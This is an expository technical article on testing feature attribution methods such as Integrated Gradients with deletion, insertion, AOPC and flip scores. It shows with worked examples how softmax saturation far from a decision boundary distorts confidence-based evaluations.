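# Evaluating feature attribution methods on input regions near and far from decision boundaries

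## Attributions, confidence and decision boundaries

Feature attribution methods are used to explain individual predictions of machine learning models. Given a model and an input, they score each feature of the input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and people view the scores as a heatmap over the image. If a network labels a photo "fireboat", the bright parts of the heatmap should be the pixels that led to that label. For a row in a table, the features are the columns. If a lender's model predicts "default" from income, existing debt and missed payments, the attributions might be −0.5 for income, +1.3 for debt and +2.2 for missed payments.

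Engineers use attributions to debug models, and specialists can use them to interpret a model's output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, so that a doctor could see which lesions contributed to a grade. Both uses depend on the attribution scores being right, and a wrong heatmap can look as convincing as a right one. Researchers usually check attributions by altering the input and measuring how much the model's confidence changes. But the size of that change depends heavily on how close the input is to the point where the model would change its answer, because of how classifiers turn their output scores into probabilities.

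### Logits, confidence and the margin

A classifier with $n$ classes computes $n$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, and predicts the class with the largest one. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's confidence is the probability $p_c$ of the class being explained. Softmax converts logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "fox" into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. It keeps the order of the classes, so the prediction stays the same, but it discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 100 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities.

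The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top class changes because two logits tie for first place. The margin is the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, which is 2 in the cat example and 0 on the boundary. A linear model with two classes has a flat boundary. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with 0, have boundaries made of many flat pieces, as Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) describe in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*.

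Terminology varies, but *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "margin" only for the distance from an input to the decision boundary in input space, and "logit margin" for the gap between outputs. An input can have a large logit margin and still lie close to the boundary if the gap shrinks steeply in some direction. Exact distances are hard to compute for deep networks, so *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses a first-order approximation, dividing the gap between two logits by the length of the gap's gradient. With a gap of 10 and a gradient of length 50, the estimated distance is only 0.2.

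### The gradient and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the plain gradient. Write $F(x)$ for the output under explanation, either a logit or a probability. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. For a linear model the gradient is the same at every input, near the boundary or far from it, and it points straight across the boundary. In a deep network it describes only the immediate surroundings of $x$.

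Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, looks further afield. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

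Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

IG satisfies a property called completeness: the scores sum to the change in output.

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To prove this, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of the gradient times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is the right-hand side. Integrating each term of the sum gives that feature's IG score, so the scores add up to the right-hand side.

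*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says completeness is valuable because it grounds the size and sign of the scores. In the lender's example, −0.5, +1.3 and +2.2 add up to 3, so under completeness the logit for "default" must be 3 higher for this applicant than for the baseline applicant, and missed payments account for 2.2 of that. Plain gradients can't be read this way. Completeness also makes the arithmetic easy to check. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total, and taking more steps if they don't.

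The difference between the two methods shows up in a one-feature example from the same paper:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output has gone from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only feature, so $x$ must be responsible. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and the plain gradient gives the only feature that matters no credit at all. For IG, the point at $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$, and the slope there is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second:

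$$\mathrm{IG} = (2 - 0)\left( \int_0^{1/2} 1 \, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0 \, d\alpha \right) = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

That matches $F(2) - F(0) = 1$, as completeness requires. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives an attribution of 2 for this example. The error probably comes from multiplying the distance of 2 by the slope of 1 without accounting for the flat half of the path. The paper's point that IG gives a nonzero score where the gradient gives zero still holds with the correct value of 1.

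If a model classified an input as positive whenever $F$ exceeded one half, its decision boundary would lie at $x = 0.5$, and the input at 2 would be well past it, where $F$ is flat. Smooth functions behave similarly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ with baseline 0 and input 1. The output rises by 0.993 between them, while the gradient at the input is 0.034.

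### Why probability gradients vanish far from the boundary

The flatness in the ReLU example belongs to the function itself. Softmax adds flatness of its own, on top of whatever the network does. Differentiating the softmax formula with the quotient rule gives two cases:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1 - p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = -p_c\, p_k \quad (k \neq c)$$

The chain rule carries this back to the input. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the terms regroup into a form that Cai (2025) uses for heatmaps in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*:

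$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \, (\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k)$$

The weights $p_k$ on the right add up to $1 - p_c$, so the gradient of the confidence is $p_c(1 - p_c)$ times a weighted average of the gradients of the gaps between the top logit and the others. This factor shrinks the result towards zero as confidence approaches 1, however steep those gaps are.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin $m$, through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. The last column of the table gives the confidence after a change to the input reduces the margin by 4.

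| Margin | Confidence $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Confidence after losing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.9975 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 0.9999999 |

Real networks reach values beyond the last row of this table. Cai describes ResNet-18, a standard image network, labelling a photo "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, which implies a margin of at least 34. The heatmap computed from the logit highlighted the animal, but the one computed from the probability did not.

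The factor is the same for every feature of a given input, so in exact arithmetic it cannot change which feature's gradient is largest. It does change the size of the scores, which affects any comparison between inputs and any sum over points with different confidences, such as IG. In the axolotl case, the numbers also become so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1.

Confidence is a poor measure of margin. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows two images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The network classified the first correctly with a confidence of 1.0 and misclassified the second with a confidence of 0.998, ranking its true class 27th. A smoothed maximum of the logits separated the images clearly, at 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second.

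One remedy is to explain the logit instead of the softmax probability, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes logit gradients as the more common choice. *GAUGE* (2026) uses the predicted class's logit to avoid this problem, and notes that taking the logarithm of the probability does not help, because its gradient with respect to the logits also goes to zero as confidence approaches 1.

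Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue against using logits. Adding the same input-dependent quantity to all of a model's logits leaves every probability unchanged, so two models that behave identically can have completely different logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas conclude that probabilities are generally the better target, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients. The objection is sound, but it applies only to single logits, because the added quantity cancels in the margin between two logits. The gradient of the margin avoids both this problem and vanishing gradients, but it explains a contrast ("cat and not dog") instead of a class.

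Whether a method explains logits or probabilities affects its results. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients did better on logits, methods that build heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps did better on probabilities, and plain gradient methods did better sometimes on one and sometimes on the other.

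### Why tests intervene on the input

An attribution usually can't be checked against a correct one, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on. Human judgement can't supply the correct attribution either. An annotator can draw a box around the butterfly in a photo, but Sundararajan and colleagues show a case where their method also highlighted the leaf beneath it, and the network may well have used the leaf. Agreement with the box measures an attribution's plausibility to people rather than its faithfulness to what the model relies on.

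A deeper difficulty is that IG attributions depend on the baseline, even for a model simple enough to write down. Sarpong and Commey take $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives each feature one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Neither result is a mistake, because each explains the change in $F$ from a different baseline.

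Researchers usually lack ground truth for attributions, but they can create it by training a model to rely on a known cue. In one protocol that Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers insert a cue word into the training texts, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether attribution methods rank the word near the top. This provides ground truth only for models deliberately altered in this way.

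For everything else, researchers replace the highest-scoring features with some other value and record how far the output falls. Removing features the model relies on should lower the output more than removing features it doesn't use. The deletion and insertion scores are systematic versions of this test.

Removing features and measuring the drop in output is a reasonable but indirect test of attributions. In the $x_1 x_2$ example with the zero baseline, setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, although IG correctly gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues worried more generally that a masked photo may look unlike anything in the training data, and that the score may fall for that reason alone. They reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of unnatural inputs from those of a faulty model or a faulty attribution method, so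 they turned to axioms such as completeness. Most of the field still uses empirical tests, since many methods satisfy attractive axioms but disagree with each other.

### Near and far: the input, the path and the masked copy

"Near the decision boundary" can describe three different objects in such a test.

One is the test input itself, the photo or table row before anyone alters it. The table of margins above shows why its margin matters. If an input has a margin of 2, an alteration that takes 4 off the margin moves the confidence from 0.881 to 0.119 and changes the model's answer. If the margin is 10, the same loss barely changes the confidence. An attribution could therefore be equally good on both inputs but look useless on the one far from the boundary.

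Points on the path from baseline to input can also be near or far from a decision boundary, which matters for IG and its relatives. Walker and colleagues call the part of the path where the logit climbs rapidly the decision region, and the parts where it hardly changes are saturated. This is a looser sense of "near", because the class being explained may become the top-scoring class outside the decision region. Even the path to a very confident input has to cross a boundary if the model gives the baseline a different class, so the test input's position alone doesn't determine whether the path comes near one.

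The last is the masked copy, the altered input that the test feeds to the model. Masked copies are generally not on the IG path, even when the replacement values come from the same baseline. Halfway along the path, every pixel is at half strength, whereas a half-masked copy keeps half the pixels at full strength and removes the rest. The test therefore checks IG's scores on inputs that IG generally didn't use to compute them.

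The masked copies of an input also cross the decision boundary within a single test. Suppose a two-class model starts with a margin of 10, and masking each successive block of pixels reduces it by exactly 2. The first three blocks together lower the confidence in the original class by less than 2 percentage points, while the next three lower it by 86 and change the predicted class, even though all six blocks contribute equally to the margin.

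## Masking features in order and scoring the confidence curve

The standard way to test an attribution is to mask features in batches, in order of their scores, and record the model's output after each batch. Researchers reduce the curve of these outputs to a single number, usually an area, which they can average over a dataset to compare attribution methods.

### The test step by step

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure that most later versions follow:

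1. Compute the attribution for the class the model predicts, and sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Overwrite the first batch of features with a replacement value.
3. Run the model on this masked copy and record its output for the original class, even if another class now comes first.
4. Mask the next batch as well, run the model again, and continue to a chosen stopping point.
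5. Plot the output against the number of masked features and take an area.

Their features were square blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. They filled the blocks with random colours and stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated each run ten times because the colours were random. As a control, they also masked blocks in random order. Destroying any part of a photo can lower the output, so a falling curve means little unless it falls faster than the random-order curve.

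Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer, gave the steepest fall in confidence on all three datasets. Heatmaps made from plain gradients did worse than random order on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. The classifier was trained on a different collection of scenes, and Samek and colleagues suspect that its gradients are unreliable on images unlike those it was trained on.

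The test uses only the order of the attributions, so multiplying them all by ten or cubing them doesn't change the result. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) take advantage of this by training a network to output good orderings directly, with the test scores as the training objective.

### Areas under, over and between the curves

Masking the highest-scoring features first is called MoRF, for "most relevant first". LeRF, "least relevant first", is the reverse. Write $x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}$ for the copy of the input with its $k$ top-ranked features masked, and $x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}$ for the copy with its $k$ bottom-ranked features masked. Samek and colleagues scored the area over the MoRF curve, averaged over images:

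$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( F(x) - F\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \Big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of masking steps and $F$ the recorded output. A steep early fall gives a large value.

The deletion and insertion scores come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, and both use the confidence $p_c$. Deletion is the area under the MoRF curve, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a baseline, restores the top-ranked features first, and takes the area under the rising curve, so higher is better. With $N$ features in total:

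$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_c\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_c\big(x^{(N-k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big)$$

LeRF appears in the second formula because restoring the top $k$ features to a baseline produces the same image as masking the other $N-k$ features of the original. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) points out that insertion is therefore LeRF masking run backwards. This holds only if masking runs to the end and both tests use the same replacement value. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion but a blurred copy of the photo for insertion. In insertion, a classifier can mistake an oval patch restored to a plain canvas for a balloon. In deletion, blurring a small patch may remove too little, since good classifiers can fill in the detail from its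 surroundings.

Deletion curves with different shapes can have the same score, because the score is the area under the curve. A score of 0.27 can come from a curve that stays at 1 until 27% of the pixels are removed and then drops straight to 0, or from one that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 54%. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows a photo of an albatross with this score and suggests reading it to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model completely stops recognizing the bird, which would be right for the first curve but not the second.

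The area between the two perturbation curves uses both orders:

$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( F\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\big) - F\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \Big)$$

With full masking and a single replacement value, this is almost the same as insertion minus deletion, which Schinagl and colleagues report as an overall score. The two differ only by terms at the ends of the curves, and these terms become negligible when there are many features.

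Hama and colleagues prove that the area between the curves is zero on average for a random ranking, however strongly the features interact. A random order and its reverse are equally likely, so at every step the two masked sets have the same distribution and the model's expected output is the same for both. The deletion score has no such fixed baseline, so a score of 0.3 may be excellent for one photo and no better than chance for another.

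### Why deletion and insertion disagree

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, prefer deletion because it starts at the original image and so tests the model close to the input being explained. Insertion from a black image starts far from that input. Both tests cover the whole range between image and baseline, so the argument applies only to the early part of each curve. With a good ranking, though, the early part usually determines most of the score. An input with a large margin is the exception, because the confidence may not change until the masked copies are far from the original.

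Novello and colleagues also found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found a similar conflict in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*. Their method searches for a path between image and baseline that picks out the most influential pixels first. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, searching from the image towards the baseline gave a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.659. Searching in the opposite direction gave 0.199 and 1.330, which is worse on deletion and much better on insertion. They chose to add the two attributions together, which gave 0.159 and 1.056.

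Interactions between features are enough to produce this conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a lender's model that predicts default. A short credit history and high credit utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but either alone adds nothing. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which features could switch from the baseline to the applicant's values. These are 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for history and utilisation, which split their joint effect.

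In this example, masking in Shapley order takes the log-odds from 9.5 above the baseline to 6.5, 4, 0 and 0, an average of 2.63. Moving credit history to the front gives 5.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, an average of 2, which is a better deletion score. For insertion, the Shapley order gives 3, 5.5, 5.5 and 9.5, an average of 5.88, while the order with history in front averages 4.5, which is worse. The results differ because the pair's effect disappears when either feature is masked but returns only when both are restored. No single ranking is best on both tests, so a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that either test is faulty.

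### The Accuracy and Softmax Information Curves

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, argue that the number of masked pixels is a poor choice of horizontal axis, because pixels carry very different amounts of information. A sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a patch of fur with the same number of pixels. They also object that measuring by area penalises methods such as XRAI that highlight whole connected regions. XRAI divides the image into segments and ranks them by their IG scores per unit of area.

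Their test starts from a fully blurred image and sharpens the top-ranked areas first. At each stage, they estimate how much information the image contains by compressing it with WebP, an image format, and dividing its file size by that of the compressed original. If the compressed original takes up 100 kilobytes and the partly sharpened copy takes up 40, the information level is 0.4. Blurred areas compress far more than detailed ones, so a method that reveals busy but irrelevant background raises the information level quickly without raising the model's confidence.

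They plot two curves against this axis:

- The Softmax Information Curve (SIC) shows the confidence on the partly revealed image divided by the confidence on the original. A value of 0.5 means that half of the original confidence has returned.
- The Accuracy Information Curve (AIC) groups the partly revealed images by information level and shows the share in each group that the model classifies correctly.

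The score is the area under each curve, and higher is better. On the image network ResNet-50, XRAI scored 0.749 on SIC, IG with a black baseline 0.515 and a random ranking 0.445. Kapishnikov and colleagues write that XRAI outperformed all other methods, but Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from a network's internal feature maps, scored slightly higher here, at 0.760. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, scored 0.552 on AIC with ResNet-50, above the 0.527 of IG with a black baseline. Either that version of IG was very poor on these images, or sharpening edges helps a classifier whether or not it relied on those edges in the original photo, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

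### The same correct ranking at two distances from the boundary

Softmax is flat far from the decision boundary, and this affects all of the confidence-based scores. Take a small logistic model that adds three feature contributions and a bias of −1 to get a logit $z$, which is also the margin because there are two classes. The model's confidence is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and masking a feature sets its contribution to 0.

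The first input lies far from the decision boundary, and its three features contribute 4, 2 and 1. The second lies near the boundary, and its features contribute 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. In both cases the attribution ranks the features correctly, and the test masks them from most to least relevant (MoRF order).

| Features masked | Far: logit | Far: confidence | Far: drop | Near: logit | Near: confidence | Near: drop |
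|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 | | 0.4 | 0.599 | |
| Largest | 2 | 0.881 | 0.12 | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.20 |
| Largest two | 0 | 0.500 | 0.38 | −0.8 | 0.310 | 0.09 |
| All three | −1 | 0.269 | 0.23 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.04 |

At the near input, the drops in confidence shrink in the same order as the contributions, but at the far input the largest contribution causes the smallest drop. Masking the first feature at the far input lowers the logit by 4, but most of that decrease occurs where confidence changes little with the logit. Masking the second feature then has a larger effect because it starts where confidence changes steeply. Someone reading the far curve would therefore wrongly conclude that the attribution ranked the least important feature first.

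The deletion score and AOPC give opposite results when used to compare the two inputs. The deletion score is 0.55 for the far input and 0.33 for the near one, so the attribution looks better near the boundary. AOPC is 0.34 for the far input and 0.20 for the near one, so the attribution looks better far from the boundary. AOPC is the starting output minus an average of the curve, so the two scores always order feature rankings for the same input the same way. They can give different orders across inputs because the starting outputs differ.

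Hama and colleagues show that, despite this distortion, ordering the features by contribution gives the best possible area for any model that is an increasing function of a sum of contributions, such as logistic regression. Masking the largest contributions first makes the logit as low as possible at every step, and a lower logit always means lower confidence. In such a model, a perfect ranking therefore gets the best area on every input, near the decision boundary or far from it.

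Real attributions are imperfect, and an input's distance from the decision boundary can change which one scores better. Suppose one attribution ranks the top feature correctly but swaps the other two, and another swaps the top two. The table gives the deletion score of each, computed on confidence and on logits. Lower scores are better.

| Masking order | Far, confidence | Near, confidence | Far, logit | Near, logit |
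|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest, middle, smallest | 0.550 | 0.327 | 0.33 | −0.73 |
| Largest, smallest, middle | 0.627 | 0.342 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Middle, largest, smallest | 0.584 | 0.360 | 1.00 | −0.60 |

When the curve uses confidence, the attribution that correctly identifies the top feature scores better than the other at the near input but worse at the far one. The contributions and the attributions' mistakes have the same proportions at both inputs, which differ only in their distance from the decision boundary. When the curve uses logits instead, the attribution with the correct top feature scores better at both inputs.

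### Normalising by the starting and fully masked outputs

An obvious response is to rescale each curve so that it starts at 1 and ends at 0:

$$\tilde{F}_k = \frac{F\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) - F(x')}{F(x) - F(x')}$$

Here $x'$ is the fully masked input. This normalization removes differences between inputs in starting confidence and total drop, so AOPC and the area under the curve rank inputs the same way. SIC is only partly normalized, since it divides by the starting confidence but doesn't subtract the confidence on the blurred image.

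Rescaling can't straighten a bent curve, however. Applied to the logistic example, it gives these values:

| Features masked | Far, confidence | Near, confidence | Both, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Largest two | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The near input's confidence curve almost matches the logit curve, because the logistic function is close to a straight line around the boundary. The two curves differ for the far input, where masking the first feature lowers confidence by only 16% of its range, although that feature supplied 57% of the total contribution.

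Dividing by the range also fails when the range is very small. If the model is about as confident on the blank image as on the photo, small fluctuations become very large normalised values. Hama and colleagues work mostly with regression models, where $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ are often close. They avoid division by measuring the area between the curve and a straight line from the starting output to the fully masked one. In a purely additive model, a random ranking scores zero on average.

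This measure is also misleading when applied to confidence far from the boundary. In the example, the far curve lies above the straight line on average, so the perfect ranking scores about −0.03. A random ranking would score lower, at about −0.10, but a reader who took zero to mean "no better than chance" would reject the perfect ranking. It is safer to subtract the score of a random order on the same input, as Samek and colleagues did with their control.

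### Repeating the test on logits

Recording the logit instead of the confidence removes the distortion from the example. The drops then equal the contributions, which are 4, 2 and 1 at the far input and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 at the near one. After rescaling, the two curves coincide.

Petsiuk and colleagues and Schinagl and colleagues record probabilities, while Gevaert and colleagues record logits. Shanklin and colleagues define their general framework for any score that rises with support for the prediction, and mention both as examples. It is easy to accidentally test an attribution on a different quantity from the one it explains. For example, Sarpong and Commey define the function to be explained as the class logit, but the original deletion test would score an attribution computed to their definition using the class probability.

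Logits have no fixed scale, so inputs with large logits dominate an average over a dataset. In the logistic example, reversing a correct ranking changes the score by the full area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. On logits, that area is 1.5 for the far input and 0.3 for the near one, so the same mistake counts five times as much on the far input. On confidence, the area is 0.14 for the far input and 0.07 for the near one. Only the rescaled logits weight the two inputs equally, with an area of 0.21 for each.

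The lack of a fixed scale also makes published scores hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report a deletion score of −0.899 and an insertion score of 1.514 for their best method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos. An average of probabilities can't be below 0 or above 1, so these scores must use another scale. They couldn't be meaningfully compared with the deletion scores of 0.12 to 0.29 that Schinagl and colleagues report on probabilities, even if the models and images were the same.

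With more than two classes, a single logit can also stay the same when the prediction changes. Take logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". If masking a region raises "dog" to 5 and changes nothing else, the cat logit stays at 4, while the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.87 to 0.27. The margin between "cat" and "dog" falls from 2 to −1, so it reflects the change, and it does not flatten out as softmax does. Lerma and Lucas's objection to single logits does not apply to the margin either. If the runner-up changes during the test, it is best to keep measuring against the original runner-up or to state that the comparison class varies.

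Using logits also doesn't remove nonlinearity inside the network. The credit example already used log-odds, which for two classes is the margin, and different rankings still scored best on deletion and insertion. A network's logits can also level off by themselves, as in the ReLU example, so a small drop in the logit doesn't prove that a feature contributed little.

The margin with a rescaled curve seems the best default for comparing rankings across inputs with different margins. Confidence is better when the question is how sure the model will appear to a user after part of the input is masked. A doctor or loan officer may act differently on a probability of 0.6 than on one of 0.95, but is unlikely to act on a logit falling from 20 to 16.

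### Counting flips instead of measuring the drop

Another option is to ignore the size of the output and check whether the top class has changed. Gevaert and colleagues propose this because the confidence in one class can stay the same while the prediction changes. If three classes have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and masking turns them into 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the confidence curve for the first class is perfectly flat across a flip. Their Minimal Subset score is the smallest number of top-ranked features whose removal causes a flip:

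$$\text{MS} = \min \Big\{ k : \arg\max_j z_j\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \neq \arg\max_j z_j(x) \Big\}$$

The insertion version counts how many top-ranked features must be added back to the baseline input before the original class scores highest. The count is the same with logits or probabilities, because softmax preserves the order of the classes.

Flip scores still depend on the margin. In the logistic example, the near input flips after one feature is masked and the far input after all three, counting the tie at 0.500 as no flip. Flip scores can also be too coarse to distinguish rankings. At the far input, masking any two features doesn't flip the prediction, so every ranking scores 3, including the reverse of the correct one. At the near input, the correct ranking scores 1 and its reverse scores 2. A test on confidence or logits would at least separate the correct ranking from its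 reverse at both inputs.

Reporting flips alongside the average drop in confidence can reveal effects that the average obscures. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photos. They then altered the most important regions in 76 test images and counted a flip whenever the detector no longer found the seal at all.

| Alteration | Mean drop in confidence | Flip rate | Mean drop without a flip |
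|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.97 | 97.33% | 0.10 |
| Noise | 0.87 | 80.00% | 0.37 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 21.33% | 0.07 |

In the blur row, the mean drop of 0.27 comes mostly from the roughly one-fifth of detections that disappeared, since the rest barely changed. Zhou and colleagues warn that the detector's confidence may be poorly calibrated, so detections scored at 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time. This affects the interpretation of the drops more than the flip rates, although whether a detection flips still depends on the threshold below which the detector discards it.

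Over a whole dataset, class flips can be summarized by accuracy curves such as AIC, except that accuracy compares the prediction with the true label, so an image the model misclassified from the start can change class without lowering it. Schinagl and colleagues computed both confidence and accuracy curves on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, masking the top-ranked regions first and then the bottom-ranked ones. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, deletion scores based on probabilities ranked all ten listed methods and variants in the same order as the area under the accuracy curve. Insertion scores also matched the order from masking the bottom-ranked regions, apart from one tie. When the gaps between methods are wide and the sample is this large, the choice between flips and confidence may make little difference to how methods rank overall, even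 though it can reverse the result on a single image.

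## Why high-information and low-information regions are tested separately

A masking test can remove the features that an attribution ranks highest or the ones it ranks lowest. Removing the top-ranked features shows whether the prediction depends on them. Removing the bottom-ranked features shows whether the top-ranked ones that remain are enough to produce the prediction. A correct attribution can do well on one test and badly on the other, so judging it requires both.

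### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of features is necessary if removing it destroys the prediction, and sufficient if keeping it alone preserves the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes this exact. Let $f_S(x)$ be the model's average output when the features in a set $S$ keep their values and the rest take random values from some reference distribution. Let $f_\emptyset$ be the average output when every feature takes a random value, and let $S^c$ be the features outside $S$. For a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

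$$S \text{ is sufficient if } |f(x) - f_S(x)| \le \epsilon, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } |f_{S^c}(x) - f_\emptyset| \le \epsilon$$

In a test with a single baseline, $f_S(x)$ is the output on a masked copy of the input and $f_\emptyset$ is the output on the baseline. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on a photo and 0.1 on a blank image. A region is sufficient if its pixels alone bring the confidence back to about 0.9, and necessary if masking it lowers the confidence to about 0.1. A region whose removal lowers the confidence to 0.5 isn't necessary in this strict sense, although it would get partial credit on a deletion curve.

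*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines necessity and sufficiency by whether the predicted class changes. A feature's value is necessary if changing that feature alone can change the class, and sufficient if the class stays the same however the other features vary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a probabilistic version, in which $P(y \mid x)$ measures how sufficient $x$ is for $y$, and $P(x \mid y)$ measures how necessary it is. If 90% of photos with a collar show dogs, but only 30% of dog photos include a collar, then a collar is nearly sufficient for "dog" but far from necessary. These percentages describe the photos, and a model trained on them may not use collars at all, whereas masking tests measure how the model itself behaves.

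### OR and AND

One property can hold without the other, even in functions of two features. For example, each feature can be either 0 or 1, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0).

| | AND | OR | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one feature removed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is each feature necessary? | Yes | No | Half the effect |
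| Is each feature sufficient? | No | Yes | Half the effect |

IG gives identical, reasonable attributions for AND, OR and their average. Written as smooth functions, AND is $x_1 x_2$ and OR is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. On the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient for $x_1$ is $\alpha$ for AND and $1 - \alpha$ for OR. Both integrate to one half, which is also the attribution for the average. Under the deletion and insertion formulas, however, AND scores a perfect 0 on deletion and 0.5 on insertion, while OR scores 0.5 on deletion and a perfect 1 on insertion. Ranking the features differently would not change these scores, because the two features are interchangeable.

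Researchers who study the internal parts of networks have the same problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses experiments that overwrite a component's activations with those from another input. Corrupting one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR, and restoring one at a time does the reverse. OR-like structure occurs in real language models, where backup components take over when a researcher disables the main one. In one case the paper cites, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the component showed only about 30% of its contribution.

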